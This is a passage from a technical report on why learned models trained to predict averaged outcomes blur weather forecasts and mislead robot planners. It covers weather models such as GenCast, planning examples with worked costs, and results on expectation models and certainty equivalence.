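After this change, five-day forecasts kept their fine detail. Subich and colleagues estimate that the new model realistically represents scales down to about 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because at scales smaller than these limits the old model had too little energy and the new one has too much.

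The effect was clearer for tropical cyclones. For those in the summer of 2022, the original model predicted winds that were too weak, and the shortfall grew with lead time. The retrained model's storms were about as strong as those in the ECMWF data it learned from. The two models predicted the storms' positions equally well. Five days ahead, for example, both put Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original model predicted a much weaker storm.

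Subich and colleagues also repeated the extra training with ordinary squared error. Those forecasts stayed blurred, so the extra training alone does not explain the improvement. Training with absolute error made the forecasts moderately sharper.

A model trained with the new loss still produces a single forecast, which shows one plausible arrangement of storms, possibly the wrong one, and gives no indication of the others. The loss also relies on each weather map containing many patterns of each size, so that a single forecast can have the right amount of variation even when its details are wrong. A single robot that either stands or falls has no such variation to match. Even within weather, the loss worked poorly for rainfall, where short-range scores got worse.

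The more general solution is to train a model to produce several forecasts. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) trained a diffusion model, the same type as DIAMOND, on single 12-hour steps only. The model's samples were still sharp after 30 steps, or 15 days, with nearly the same energy as real weather at every scale. GraphCast's forecasts were blurrier at 15 days than at one day.

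When Price and colleagues averaged 50 of GenCast's sharp samples, the result was blurred much like GraphCast's single forecast. This similarity is strong evidence that GraphCast's blur comes from averaging over possible outcomes rather than from a weakness in its architecture.

Averaging can also bias quantities that depend nonlinearly on the state, such as wind speed. GraphCast and GenCast both predict wind as an eastward and a northward component, and wind speed is the length of that vector. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the east or from the west, the average components are zero, and so is the speed computed from them. Price and colleagues found a large negative bias in GraphCast's wind speeds and very little in GenCast's, which they computed separately for each sample.

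In *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), ECMWF trained its own model on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a single number, the CRPS is the same as the energy score that Song and colleagues used for traffic. The score rewards distance between predictions, which stops them from collapsing onto one value. For most variables and lead times up to about two weeks, the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period meant to cover the range of what could happen.

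### Averaging or too few examples?

A weather model can also miss an extreme for reasons other than averaging. Record heat has never occurred before in that place, so the network may not have learned to predict it. This corresponds to the network in the ice example whose 50 training crossings included no falls.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast and two other single-forecast models underestimated how often local temperature and wind records were broken and by how much, with larger errors for larger records. They concluded that such models have trouble extrapolating. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object that a perfect forecast of the average would show the same pattern.

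Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and the ideal average forecast has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. On days that turn out three standard deviations above normal, the forecast averages $0.8^2\times3=1.92$ standard deviations above normal, a shortfall of 1.08. On days four standard deviations above normal, the shortfall is 1.44. This is Galton's regression to the mean, which occurs even with unlimited training data and adds to the kind this report is about.

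Scoring a model only on extremes also rewards it for predicting them too often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) shows that the best forecast under such a score is the average of the extreme outcomes alone, however unlikely they were. If an engineer scored models of the icy patch only on crossings that ended in a fall, a model that always predicted a fall would get a perfect score.

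A better test is to look at models that are trained on similar data but predict a range of outcomes. If scarce examples were the main problem, these models should miss heat records too. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined local heat records in 2022 at lead times of up to five days. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics ensemble. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a model trained on CRPS, and 11% to 21% for an operational version of GenCast.

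Networks trained on a few decades of weather can assign a non-negligible probability to heat that a place has never had. The size of the gap between them and the physics ensemble is less informative than it seems, because that ensemble is known to be too narrow for surface temperature. A simple statistical correction reduced the ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%. The learned models also missed more records when checked at weather stations, about half, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

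Van Velthoven and colleagues examined events that exceeded the old records by larger margins and found mixed results. For heat at least two local standard deviations above the record, two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than the physics ensemble over all cases. In the 28 cases where such heat occurred, its error was 18% larger than the ensemble's. Its advantage came from fewer false alarms, and it gave such heat only about two-thirds of the probability warranted by how often it occurred. A shortage of examples could explain that, but so could chance, since 28 neighboring grid points and times may belong to very few heatwaves. For wind, the learned models' advantage often shrank or disappeared for larger margins above the record and longer lead times.

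A new local record may also resemble weather from another place in the training data, so none of this shows how a model would respond to conditions that are new everywhere. Wessel and colleagues recommend testing this more directly by removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the model.

The balance between the two causes probably differs by type of extreme. Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast barely smooths temperature near the ground, which depends heavily on elevation, and that its five-day forecasts already had a realistic share of very hot and very cold days. Averaging may therefore explain less about missed heat records than about missed storms. The evidence that averaging weakens tropical cyclones is much stronger. Subich and colleagues retrained the model with a different loss on the same years of data as the original model's last stage of training, and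 its cyclones regained the missing strength even though retraining added no new storms.

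## How does an averaged prediction mislead a planner?

A planner needs the average cost of an action over all its possible outcomes. If its model predicts the mean, it calculates the cost of the average outcome instead. With $s'$ for the next state and $C$ for the cost, the two quantities are

$$\text{needed: }\mathbb{E}[C(s')],\qquad\text{calculated: }C(\mathbb{E}[s']).$$

The cost of the average state equals the average cost over the possible states when the cost is linear in the state, but the two usually differ otherwise. Huang points out that a planner can still use the first in place of the second when its model predicts the whole distribution, if it reduces that prediction to the mean before computing the cost.

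### Which way the error goes

For costs that curve in only one direction, Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error. A straight line between two points on the graph of a convex cost lies above the graph, so

$$C(\mathbb{E}[s'])\le\mathbb{E}[C(s')].$$

A planner that relies on the averaged prediction underestimates convex costs. Suppose a robot reaches a wall at either 0 or 2 m/s, with equal probability, and the damage is the square of its speed. The average damage is 2, but the planner calculates a damage of 1 because it uses the average speed of 1 m/s.

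For a concave cost, which rises steeply at first and then more slowly, the inequality reverses. If a gripper is equally likely to miss its target by 0 or 1 m and the cost is the square root of the distance, the average cost is 0.5, but the cost at the average distance is 0.71. The planner therefore overestimates the cost and may reject a good action.

A failure check adds a penalty that jumps at a threshold. This penalty function is neither convex nor concave, so the planner can either underestimate or overestimate the expected penalty. If a fall has probability $p$ and adds a penalty $L$, the planner's estimate is too low by $pL$ when the averaged state passes the check and too high by $(1-p)L$ when it fails.

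### The icy route and the detour

Suppose crossing the ice carries a penalty of 10 for time and energy, plus 1,000 if the robot falls, and a detour over dry floor always carries a penalty of 15. At a 2% risk of falling, the expected penalty for the ice is $10+0.02\times1000=30$, so the robot should take the detour. But the averaged height of 1.231 m passes the failure check, so the planner calculates a penalty of 10 for the ice and sends the robot across.

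The detour is better when $10+1000p>15$, that is, when the risk $p$ exceeds 0.5%. But the check on the averaged height returns "fall" only once the risk reaches about 58%.

| Probability of a fall | Expected cost of the ice | Cost the planner calculates | Better route | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 10 | Ice | Ice |
| 2% | 30 | 10 | Detour | Ice |
| 10% | 110 | 10 | Detour | Ice |
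| 50% | 510 | 10 | Detour | Ice |
| 60% | 610 | 1,010 | Detour | Detour |

At a 2% risk, the mistake raises the average cost by 15 per crossing. This is hard to notice from a few trials because 98% of crossings go well, at a cost 5 lower than the detour's.

Increasing the penalty for a fall does not help. If an engineer raised it from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the planner would still calculate a cost of 10 for the ice at a 2% risk, because it adds the penalty only when the predicted state fails the check.

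### A threshold that nobody chose

When the risk of falling is between 0.5% and 58%, the planner acts as if it were zero. Some engineers ignore small risks on purpose, for example by accepting any route with a probability of failure below a stated limit. This rule can also lead to the wrong route, but the engineer can calculate how large the resulting loss might be.

With a limit of 1%, the rule rejects the ice at a 2% risk. Its worst mistake is to accept a risk just below 1%, where the ice costs 20 on average and the detour costs 15. With a limit of 5%, the rule accepts the ice at a 2% risk, as the averaging planner does. This limit allows a loss of up to 45 per crossing, compared with up to about 574 for the averaging planner.

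An engineer can set a stricter limit when a failure would be more serious, but the 58% limit does not depend on how bad a fall would be.

Deliberate rules can also allow too much risk. A 5% limit on the chance of falling at each step allows every step on the ice, although a robot that takes 50 steps has a 64% chance of falling. An engineer can fix this by applying the limit to the whole route, but only if the model predicts a probability of falling, which a single averaged height doesn't provide.

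### A safe route rejected

Averaging can also make a safe action look dangerous. In the earlier example, the robot passes 1 m to the left or right of an obstacle's center and collides only within 0.5 m of it. If the obstacle is a pillar on a direct route, the true cost of that route is 10, because the robot misses the pillar on either side.

If the robot passes on the left with probability $q$, its averaged position is $1-2q$ metres to the right of the pillar's center. This is within 0.5 m of the center whenever $q$ is between 25% and 75%. The planner then predicts a certain collision, calculates a cost of 1,010, and takes the detour, which has a cost of 15.

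That mistake adds only 5 to the cost, because another low-cost route is available. If the only other route were the ice, the planner would compare 1,010 with 10 and choose the ice, whose expected cost is 30. Overestimating the cost of one route can therefore lead the planner to choose a dangerous one.

The two examples differ in the shape of the set of safe states. On the ice, every height above 0.70 m is safe, so the average of several safe heights is also safe. A set that contains every average of its members is called convex. When the safe set is convex, a planner that checks averages won't reject as unsafe an action whose outcomes are all safe. The pillar leaves a hole in the set of safe positions, so the average of several safe positions can lie inside the pillar.

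### One model, two planners

Huang's second experiment with MDN-VJEPA, his mixture density model, includes both errors. A point robot travels from left to right in 12 steps, past a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 0.18 halfway along. The planner chooses a single number, $u$, between −0.55 and 0.55, which sets how far the path bends up or down. A hidden branch then adds or subtracts 0.24, so halfway along the robot is near a height of $u+0.24$ or $u-0.24$. Each step also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.018. The cost is the length of the path, plus 8 for a collision.

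Huang trained the models on 8,000 simulated trajectories and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The planner then compared 41 values of $u$ from each of 160 new starting positions. In the main comparison, one planner reduced the mixture's prediction to its mean trajectory, and another calculated the expected cost from 128 samples of the same model's full distribution.

| What the planner used | Collisions | Average path length | Average true cost |
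|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the mixture | 55.6% | 1.197 | 5.65 |
| Full distribution of the same mixture | 0.25% | 1.163 | 1.18 |
| Separately trained deterministic network | 55.9% | 1.196 | 5.67 |
| Samples from a single Gaussian | 0.00% | 1.454 | 1.45 |
| Two or more exact paths with probabilities | 6.0% | 1.162 | 1.64 |
| Samples from the true simulator | 0.18% | 1.162 | 1.18 |

The simulator's formulas explain the first row. For a robot that starts level with the obstacle, the best choice is $u=0$. The robot then passes at a height of about 0.24 or −0.24, and both paths clear the disc. But their average runs almost through the disc's center, so the mean-only planner rejects this action. Instead, it picks a $u$ of about 0.22, which gives the shortest path whose average clears the disc. The average then passes at 0.183, just outside the disc, while the branches pass at 0.46 and −0.02. The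 lower branch hits the obstacle almost head-on and has a probability of about 58%, close to the collision rate that Huang reports.

Huang also varied the collision penalty from 2 to 16 without retraining. The mean-only planner still collided in about 56% of cases and the full-distribution planner in about 0.25%, as expected from the argument about the ice.

With the single Gaussian, the planner avoided collisions but took paths about 25% longer than with the mixture. At $u=0$, the Gaussian puts more than half of its probability inside the obstacle's range of heights, so the planner moves away. According to the formulas, paths as long as the ones it took come from values of $u$ at the end of the allowed range, where both branches pass the obstacle on the same side. Even there, a Gaussian with the right mean and variance gives about a 10% chance of being at the obstacle's height halfway along,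 so the planner would probably have gone farther if the range had allowed it.

The model with exact paths, which adapts Branch-JEPA's approach, predicted both branches but no random variation around them, so its planner passed too close to the obstacle and collided in 6% of cases. A planner can therefore still collide when its model avoids averaging the branches but leaves out ordinary noise.

A planner can also use the same mixture to limit risk. When Huang's planner required the predicted probability of a collision to be below 5%, the actual collision rate was 0.95%. Another version used the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes. It collided in 0.16% of cases and took slightly longer paths.

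These planners depended on accurate failure probabilities. The mixture's estimates were wrong by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 35 for the single Gaussian and 46 for the deterministic network. The mixture used for planning had an extra training term that made its direct predictions agree better with predictions built up step by step. This term reduced the disagreement by about 22% but increased the average error in failure probabilities to 5.0 points. Both versions of the mixture had a collision rate of 0.25%.

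The evidence for the mechanism is strong, because the first two rows use the same trained model and differ only in what the planner does with its predictions. The size of the effect here is weak evidence for its size on other robots. The work is a preprint by one author, who built the simulator to illustrate the problem, and the simulated robot can't correct its path once it has started.

The failures were also common. The formulas in Huang's appendix give each branch a probability between about 32% and 68%, depending on $u$. If the branch into the obstacle had been as rare as the fall on the ice, the planner would have collided in about 2% of runs, not 56%. The experiment is therefore more like the pillar example than the ice example, and it doesn't test how well a model learns branches that appear only a few times in its data.

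### A canoeist above a waterfall

The Wet-Chicken benchmark is also a simulation, but it looks less artificial. A canoeist tries to stay as close as possible to the waterfall at the end of a river five units long. His reward at each step is minus his distance from the waterfall, and if he goes over, he starts again at the top of the river.

Suppose he is in midstream at position 4 and does not paddle. By the task's formulas, the current would carry him to between 2.5 and 6.5, with every position equally likely. There is a 37.5% chance that it carries him past 5, which takes him over the edge and back to 0. His average next position is 2.34, but he can't end up there, because he will be either at 0 or between 2.5 and 5.

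The reward is linear in position, so the averaged position gives the correct expected reward for this step. The error appears at the next step. A canoeist who doesn't paddle can't reach the edge in one step from the averaged position, so a deterministic rollout gives no chance of going over. The true probability of going over on the second step is about 20%.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained several models on 2,500 random transitions from this task, then used five-step rollouts from each model to train a policy, a network that chooses the canoeist's action from his position. A standard network had the lowest squared error, 1.289, but its policy earned an average reward of −2.71. Their preferred network received random numbers as an extra input, so it could represent both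 staying in the river and going over. Its squared error was higher, 1.347, but its policy earned a better average reward, −2.37. A planner that used the true dynamics scored −2.34.

This is good evidence that the model with the lowest squared error isn't always the best one for choosing actions. However, Depeweg and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the standard network's predictions during rollouts, so they compared a fixed-width Gaussian around the mean with a more flexible distribution. That makes the experiment an imperfect test of a deterministic model. A random input was also not enough by itself, since another network that had one but was trained by a different method scored −2.67, hardly better than the standard network.

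Squared error can also mislead for reasons unrelated to branches. To choose between actions, a planner needs to predict how their outcomes differ. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ran different action sequences from the same simulator state. They split each model's error into a part shared by all the actions and a part that differed between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed ranked the actions better than correcting only the shared part, even though it left a larger squared error. In a separate study of LeWorldModel, however, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks.

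### Values for states that cannot occur

Many planners look only a few steps ahead and add a learned estimate of the rewards that will follow the last predicted state, called that state's value. If the state can't occur, real experience has never corrected this estimate.

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) calls the values of impossible states "essentially arbitrary". They depend on how the engineer initialized the value function and on how it generalizes from other states. The paper studies Dyna, a family of methods that learns values from both real and model-simulated transitions. When the model predicts an impossible next state, the update pulls the value of a real state towards the impossible state's arbitrary value.

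One experiment used a grid world with a goal in the center and a border that the agent couldn't enter. The agent's model was perfect except that it wrongly predicted moves into the border, and all initial values were set to 1. Methods that updated the values of real states towards the values of simulated states learned high values for the squares beside the border, so the agent kept walking towards the border instead of the goal.

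They also tested models trained by squared error on three standard tasks. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three methods that could update the values of real states towards those of simulated ones did worse than Q-learning, which uses no model. In Cartpole, only one of the three did. Aminmansour and colleagues proposed a fourth method, which runs the model backwards from real states. A backward model can also average, because several states can lead to the same next state, and the result can be an impossible earlier state. But the method updates that state's value from a real state, so the arbitrary value doesn't spread directly to real states. It did better than the other three methods on all three tasks when the model was trained in advance.

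These experiments show what can happen once a model predicts impossible states, but none showed that averaging caused those states. In the grid world, Aminmansour and colleagues inserted the flaw by hand, and on the standard tasks other model errors could have produced the same result.

For the robot and the pillar, the averaged position is inside the pillar, where the robot has never been. A planner without a collision check has to rely on the learned value there. If that value is high, the planner may choose an action for a reward that doesn't exist. If it is low, the planner will avoid the action, and the robot won't collect the experience that could show the action is good.

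### Searching over many actions

So far, the planner has compared only a few actions. Real planners compare hundreds or thousands and choose the one with the lowest predicted cost. This favors good actions, but also actions whose costs the model underestimates.

Suppose the robot can cross the ice at different speeds. Doubling the speed halves the route's cost of 10 but quadruples the 2% risk of falling. A planner that compares half, normal and double speed picks double speed. It calculates a cost of 5, but the expected cost is 85 because the risk is 8%. If the planner can search all speeds up to six times normal, it chooses about 5.4 times normal, where the risk is just below 58%. It calculates a cost of less than 2, but the expected cost is about 580.

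The search therefore increases the risk as well as overlooking it. Faster crossings score better until the failure check returns "fall", so the search picks a speed just below that point. The mean-only planner in Huang's experiment did the same when it chose a path whose average only just cleared the obstacle.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how longer searches affect plans made with learned models. In one task, an agent had to move between two rooms through a door. The planner used DINO-WM as its model and searched with the cross-entropy method, sampling 300 action sequences in each round and keeping the best 30. The researchers executed the current plan after every round to measure its success rate, which rose to 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, the success rate was 28%.

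Tian and colleagues also compared candidate plans within a round. At round 10, about 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing largely based on model error.

Tian and colleagues traced the errors in this task to stored positions that disagreed with the training images, not to averaged branches. The mismatch made the model underestimate how far an action moved the agent. Correcting the positions and retraining raised the success rate to 82%. The experiment still supports the general argument about search, because a planner will favor actions whose cost is underestimated, whatever caused the error.

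The effect also varies between systems. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

Other results are mixed too. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), a planner improved its actions by following the gradient of the predicted cost. As it took more gradient steps, the predicted error kept falling, but the gap between predicted and real results nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. By contrast, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that all overestimated their rewards by similar amounts. It found no evidence that adding gradient-based optimization to a sampling planner made it exploit the model more.

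A model that samples its predictions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With 128 samples, an action with a 2% risk of failure shows no failures about 7.5% of the time. If a planner compares 41 such actions, using independent samples for each, there is a 96% chance that at least one will appear safe, and the planner may choose it for that reason. Drawing more samples for the leading candidates would expose many of these cases. A mixture model can avoid the problem if one of its components represents the failure, because the planner can read that component's probability directly.

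### When replanning helps

In model predictive control, the robot replans after every action, so each new rollout starts from the robot's measured state, which is either standing or on the floor, rather than from an average of the two.

Replanning works well when the agent can recover from a bad outcome. In the two-room task, an agent that stops on the wrong side of the wall can make a new plan from there. When Tian and colleagues allowed this, the agent solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% by the end of its second.

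If a fallen robot could get up at a cost of 10 instead of 1,000, the expected cost of crossing the ice at a 2% risk of falling would be 10.2, and crossing would be the right decision. The detour would be better only when the risk exceeded 50%. Because the failure check is triggered at 58%, the averaging planner would choose the wrong route only for risks between 50% and 58%, and the mistake would add less than 1 to the expected cost of each crossing.

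Replanning before each step does not correct the mistake. Each time, the robot measures that it is standing, the model predicts a height of 1.231 m, which passes the check, and the new plan repeats the mistake in the old one. On a 50-step patch, the robot still has a 64% chance of falling, however often it replans. If the fall breaks the robot, the next measurement comes too late. The linear network from the previous section would predict a fall at step 43, but a planner that looks only 40 steps ahead would never reach that step.

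Frequent measurements can prevent a fall if it develops slowly enough. With time steps as short as Hopper's, a falling robot begins to tilt many steps before it reaches the floor. Once the tilt shows which branch has begun, the model no longer has to average over both, and a new plan may still prevent the fall if some action can restore the robot's balance from that position. On ice, where the robot's feet have little grip, such an action may not exist.

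Replanning can also correct the false alarm at the pillar, but only if the robot starts along the direct route. After a few steps it will be moving left or right, and the model can predict a single path around the pillar. A planner that rejects the route at the start never gets this information. If the choice between routes can wait, the robot could approach the pillar and choose once it has started to turn left or right.

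In Wet-Chicken, the policies chose each action from the canoeist's real position, measured afresh at each step, and he could always paddle back after going over the waterfall. The policy trained with the standard network still did worse, because its training had already determined how close to the edge it would let him drift.

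## When is the average good enough to plan with?

The planner on the ice chose the wrong route because its failure check is a step function of height. Suppose the engineer replaces the check with a penalty proportional to lost height, scaled so that a full fall costs 1,000. The averaged height of 1.231 m is 1.9 cm below standing, so the planner calculates a penalty of

$$1000\times\frac{1.25-1.231}{0.95}=20.$$

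This equals the true expected penalty, $0.02\times1000$. Adding the 10 for time and energy brings the total for the ice to 30, so the planner correctly takes the detour, which totals 15. The model still predicts a height that never occurs, but here the error doesn't affect the decision.

### Values that are linear in the features

Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Expectation Models*, give the general condition. An expectation model is a dynamics model meant to output the expected next state or feature vector, which is what squared error trains a network to predict. Wan and colleagues pair it with a linear value function, which multiplies each feature in the vector $x$ by a fixed weight and adds up the results, $v(x)=\mathbf w^\top x$. If $p(x'\mid x,a)$ is the probability of each next feature vector $x'$ and $\hat x(x,a)$ is their average, then

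$$\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,a)\,\mathbf w^\top x'=\mathbf w^\top\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,a)\,x'=\mathbf w^\top\hat x(x,a).$$

If the value function is linear in the state vector that the model predicts, the expected value of the next state equals the value of the average next state. The planner can therefore use the average in place of the whole distribution. The model can predict the expected reward separately, as a single number. Planning with the expectation model then gives the same values as planning with the full distribution, however many possible next states there are.

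Wan and colleagues add that if the value function is not linear, the value of the average outcome is unlikely to equal the average value of the outcomes for general distributions. Only a linear function, plus a constant if needed, makes the two equal for every distribution. For them to be equal for every mixture of any two outcomes, the function's graph must follow the straight line between each pair.

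How much a curved cost matters depends on its shape. The table compares four penalties on the ice, all of which are zero if the robot stands and 1,000 if it falls. At a 2% risk of falling, the true expected penalty is therefore 20 in every row, and the detour is actually the better route whenever that risk is above 0.5%.

| Penalty for lost height | Penalty at the averaged height | Planner's choice at a 2% risk | Risk above which the planner takes the detour |
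|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to its square root | 141 | Detour | 0.0025% |
| Proportional to it | 20 | Detour | 0.5% |
| Proportional to its square | 0.4 | Ice | 7.1% |
| Failure check at 0.70 m | 0 | Ice | 58% |

The proportional penalty is exact only if the predicted average is exact. At a risk of 0.5%, the average height is 4.75 mm below standing, so an ordinary prediction error of 5 mm is enough to change the planner's choice. A harmless 1.9 cm crouch on dry floor also incurs a penalty of 20. If some falls ended with the robot on its knees at 0.65 m and did the same damage as a full fall, their penalty would be only 632.

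A linear value function can still depend nonlinearly on the state, because its features can be nonlinear functions of the state, such as a fall flag. Wan and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, each present half the time but never together. Their averages are both 0.5, which isn't enough to determine that they never coincide. If we add a third feature that is present exactly when both are, its average is zero, and the three averages together determine the whole distribution.

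The number of averages this method needs grows quickly with the number of features. Describing every combination of $n$ yes-or-no features takes $2^n-1$ averages, or 2,047 for 11 features, so an engineer has to choose the combinations that matter for the value or train a network to find them. Describing the distribution directly also takes many numbers. Wan and colleagues point out that the average of a vector of $m$ numbers has $m$ entries, but the next two levels of detail have $m\times m$ and $m\times m\times m$. For Hopper's 11 numbers, that is 11, 121 and 1,331 entries.

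Planning with the average requires a linear value function, but the dynamics model should usually be nonlinear. Wan and colleagues built a task with two states, described by a single feature equal to 0.5 in one and −0.1 in the other. A linear model can only multiply that feature by a fixed factor for each action, so it can't predict the correct average from both states. Planning with the best linear model gave the value function a weight of 0.953, while learning from the real data gave 8.89. Wan and colleagues prove that a model flexible enough to predict the correct average in every state would lead to the same solution as the real data, provided that planning starts from the same mix of states as the data.

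The result also covers only one predicted step. After 50 steps on the ice, the robot has fallen in 64% of runs, so the expected penalty for lost height is 636. The "linear" network described earlier, whose rollout follows the true mean, also gives 636. The "flat" network, which predicts 1.231 m at every step, gives 20. Both networks predict the first step correctly, so even with a linear cost, errors later in a rollout can give a planner the wrong penalty.

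### When the best next action depends on the branch

Wan and colleagues considered an agent with a fixed way of choosing actions. In *Planning with Expectation Models for Control*, Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to an agent that uses the model to improve its choices. They found that it matters whether the agent learns state values, described in the previous section, or action values, which give the expected total reward after taking a particular action in a given state.

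To update a state value, the planner predicts the average next state $\bar s(s,a)$ for each action available now, calculates its value, and keeps the best:

$$\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbf w^\top\bar s(s,a)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the expected reward, and the factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The averaging comes before the choice, which is correct because the agent has to choose before it knows the outcome.

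The usual update for an action value includes the next choice as well:

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[\max_{a'}\mathbf w_{a'}^\top s'\right].$$

The agent chooses its next action after it has seen the next state $s'$, so the maximum over actions belongs inside the average. An expectation model provides only the average of $s'$, so the planner has to average before it chooses. Because the maximum of several linear functions is convex, this reversed order never overestimates the future value and often underestimates it.

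Kudashkina and colleagues demonstrate this with a three-state example. In state 1, action A leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In state 2, action A ends the run with a reward of 0 and action B ends it with −5. In state 3, the rewards are swapped. An agent that sees which state it has reached can always choose the action with a reward of 0, so the value of taking A in state 1 is 0.

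Suppose the model represents the states by one-hot coding. The average outcome of A is then half state 2 and half state 3. In this averaged state, the action value of A is $\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(-5)=-2.5$, and that of B is $\tfrac12(-5)+\tfrac12(0)=-2.5$. The planner therefore calculates −2.5 for an action that is worth 0, even though its model and its action values in states 2 and 3 are exact. Using state values avoids the error, because both states are worth 0 to an agent that chooses well, and the average of their values is also 0.

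The same thing would happen to a robot on the ice that might slip left or right and could save itself by grabbing the rail on that side. The averaged state contains no slip, so grabbing either rail looks like a bad choice. A planner that averages before choosing would not account for the robot's ability to see which way it is slipping.

In Kudashkina and colleagues' experiment, an agent that learned action values from real experience reached an average reward close to −0.25. This was the best it could do, because it chose at random 10% of the time and half of those choices would be wrong, each lowering the reward by 5. An agent that updated action values with a learned expectation model could not match this result.

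A repeat of the test used a corridor of nine squares, where a third of moves went the opposite way. An agent that planned with action values and the true model did as well as one that learned from experience. When an expectation model replaced the true one, the planner did not reach the best behavior in 20,000 runs. This result contradicts Sorg and Singh's (2010) proposal to plan with an expectation model and linear action values.

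An agent can still store action values, as long as it doesn't use them to choose an action at an averaged state. Kudashkina and colleagues propose three ways to choose actions using state values. The agent can use the model to evaluate each action just before acting, store those evaluations in a separate table or network, or use them to train a policy. They tested all three in a corridor where the goal switched ends every 500 runs. The agent recovered fastest after each switch when it evaluated each action just before acting, but this method needs the most computation when the agent has to act.

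A model can represent the end of a run as a vector of zeros. If there is a 2% chance of a fall that ends the run, the average feature vector is 0.98 times the average for the other outcomes. A linear value function with no constant then correctly gives 0.98 times the value of carrying on, and the expected reward can include the penalty for the fall. A planner can therefore handle a rare fall correctly with an averaged prediction, if the engineer chooses features and a value function that allow this.

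Even so, Kudashkina and colleagues do not recommend long rollouts with an expectation model, because the averaged state may not match any real observation. Many robot planners, including the one by Nagabandi and colleagues, depend on such rollouts.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Control theory has a case in which an engineer can plan many steps ahead with averages even though the cost is curved. Suppose the next state is

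$$x'=ax+bu+\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the action, $a$ and $b$ are constants and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The cost is $q$ times the square of the next state plus $r$ times the square of the action, where $q$ and $r$ are positive constants. The expected cost is

$$q(ax+bu)^2+ru^2+q\sigma^2.$$

A planner that uses the average next state leaves out the last term. Because the cost is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the planner's estimate of the expected cost is too low, but it is too low by the same amount for every action. The planner therefore still ranks the actions correctly and chooses the best one.

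The argument extends to any number of steps by working backwards from the end. If the future cost from a state is $px^2+c$, its expected value after the next step is $p(ax+bu)^2$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the action. Choosing the best action leaves a future cost of the same form, with new values of $p$ and $c$. The same holds for vectors, with matrices in place of $a$, $b$, $p$, $q$ and $r$. The best action is therefore the one the planner would choose if it knew for certain that the noise would be zero, which is why this property is called certainty equivalence.

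The noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve. It could push the state equally hard in either of two opposite directions, splitting the outcomes into two branches whose average never occurs. The averaged prediction still leads to the best action, even when the branches are far apart, as long as the planner can measure the state before each action.

Certainty equivalence also relies on several other assumptions. The ice violates an important one, that the variance of the noise doesn't depend on the state or the action. Choosing the ice over the dry floor raises the variance of the next height from almost nothing to 0.0177 m². With the squared penalty in the table above, the averaging planner leaves out 19.6 of the 20 for the ice and almost nothing for the detour, so the error changes the ranking. If every route crossed equally slippery ice, the missing amount would be the same for all of them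 and the planner could ignore it.

The dynamics must also be linear, the noise must be independent from one step to the next, and neither the state nor the action can have a hard limit. With a limit such as a table edge or a motor's maximum force, the result no longer holds exactly.

Ordinary robots often nearly meet these conditions when they operate near a target, because most smooth dynamics are nearly linear and most smooth costs nearly quadratic over a small enough range. If a robot's height varies around standing with a standard deviation of 1 cm, planning with the average height leaves only 0.11 out of the expected squared penalty, which is small compared with the difference of 5 between the two safe routes. This helps explain why deterministic models work well for many tasks in which the robot's state stays close to its average.

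### Latent states trained to predict value

Some planners learn to predict rewards and values instead of applying a hand-written cost to a predicted state. MuZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games and Atari games, predicts a single latent state for each action and trains separate outputs to calculate the reward and value from it. TD-MPC2, the planner used for the simulated humanoids in an earlier section, also predicts a single latent state for each action, and predicts rewards and values from latent states.

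The reward and value outputs are also averages, which is what the planner needs. If crossing the ice has a 2% chance of a fall and a fall has a reward of −1,000, the best prediction of the reward is −20. MuZero's latent state only has to contain enough information for the outputs to be accurate, so it doesn't have to resemble either a standing or a fallen robot. TD-MPC2 also trains its predicted features to match those of the actual next observation, so the features can still be averages, but the reward and value outputs are trained to make the right predictions from them.

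For any starting state and fixed sequence of actions, the expected reward at each later step is a single number, so a flexible enough deterministic network can learn it exactly, even if the outcomes split into many branches. Learning it may still be slow, because predicting −20 instead of 0 reduces the squared error by only 2%, which is as weak a training signal as for the averaged height. A model that predicts only rewards and values would also need retraining if the reward changed, for example if a repair reduced the penalty for falling, whereas a model that predicts states could use the new penalty immediately.

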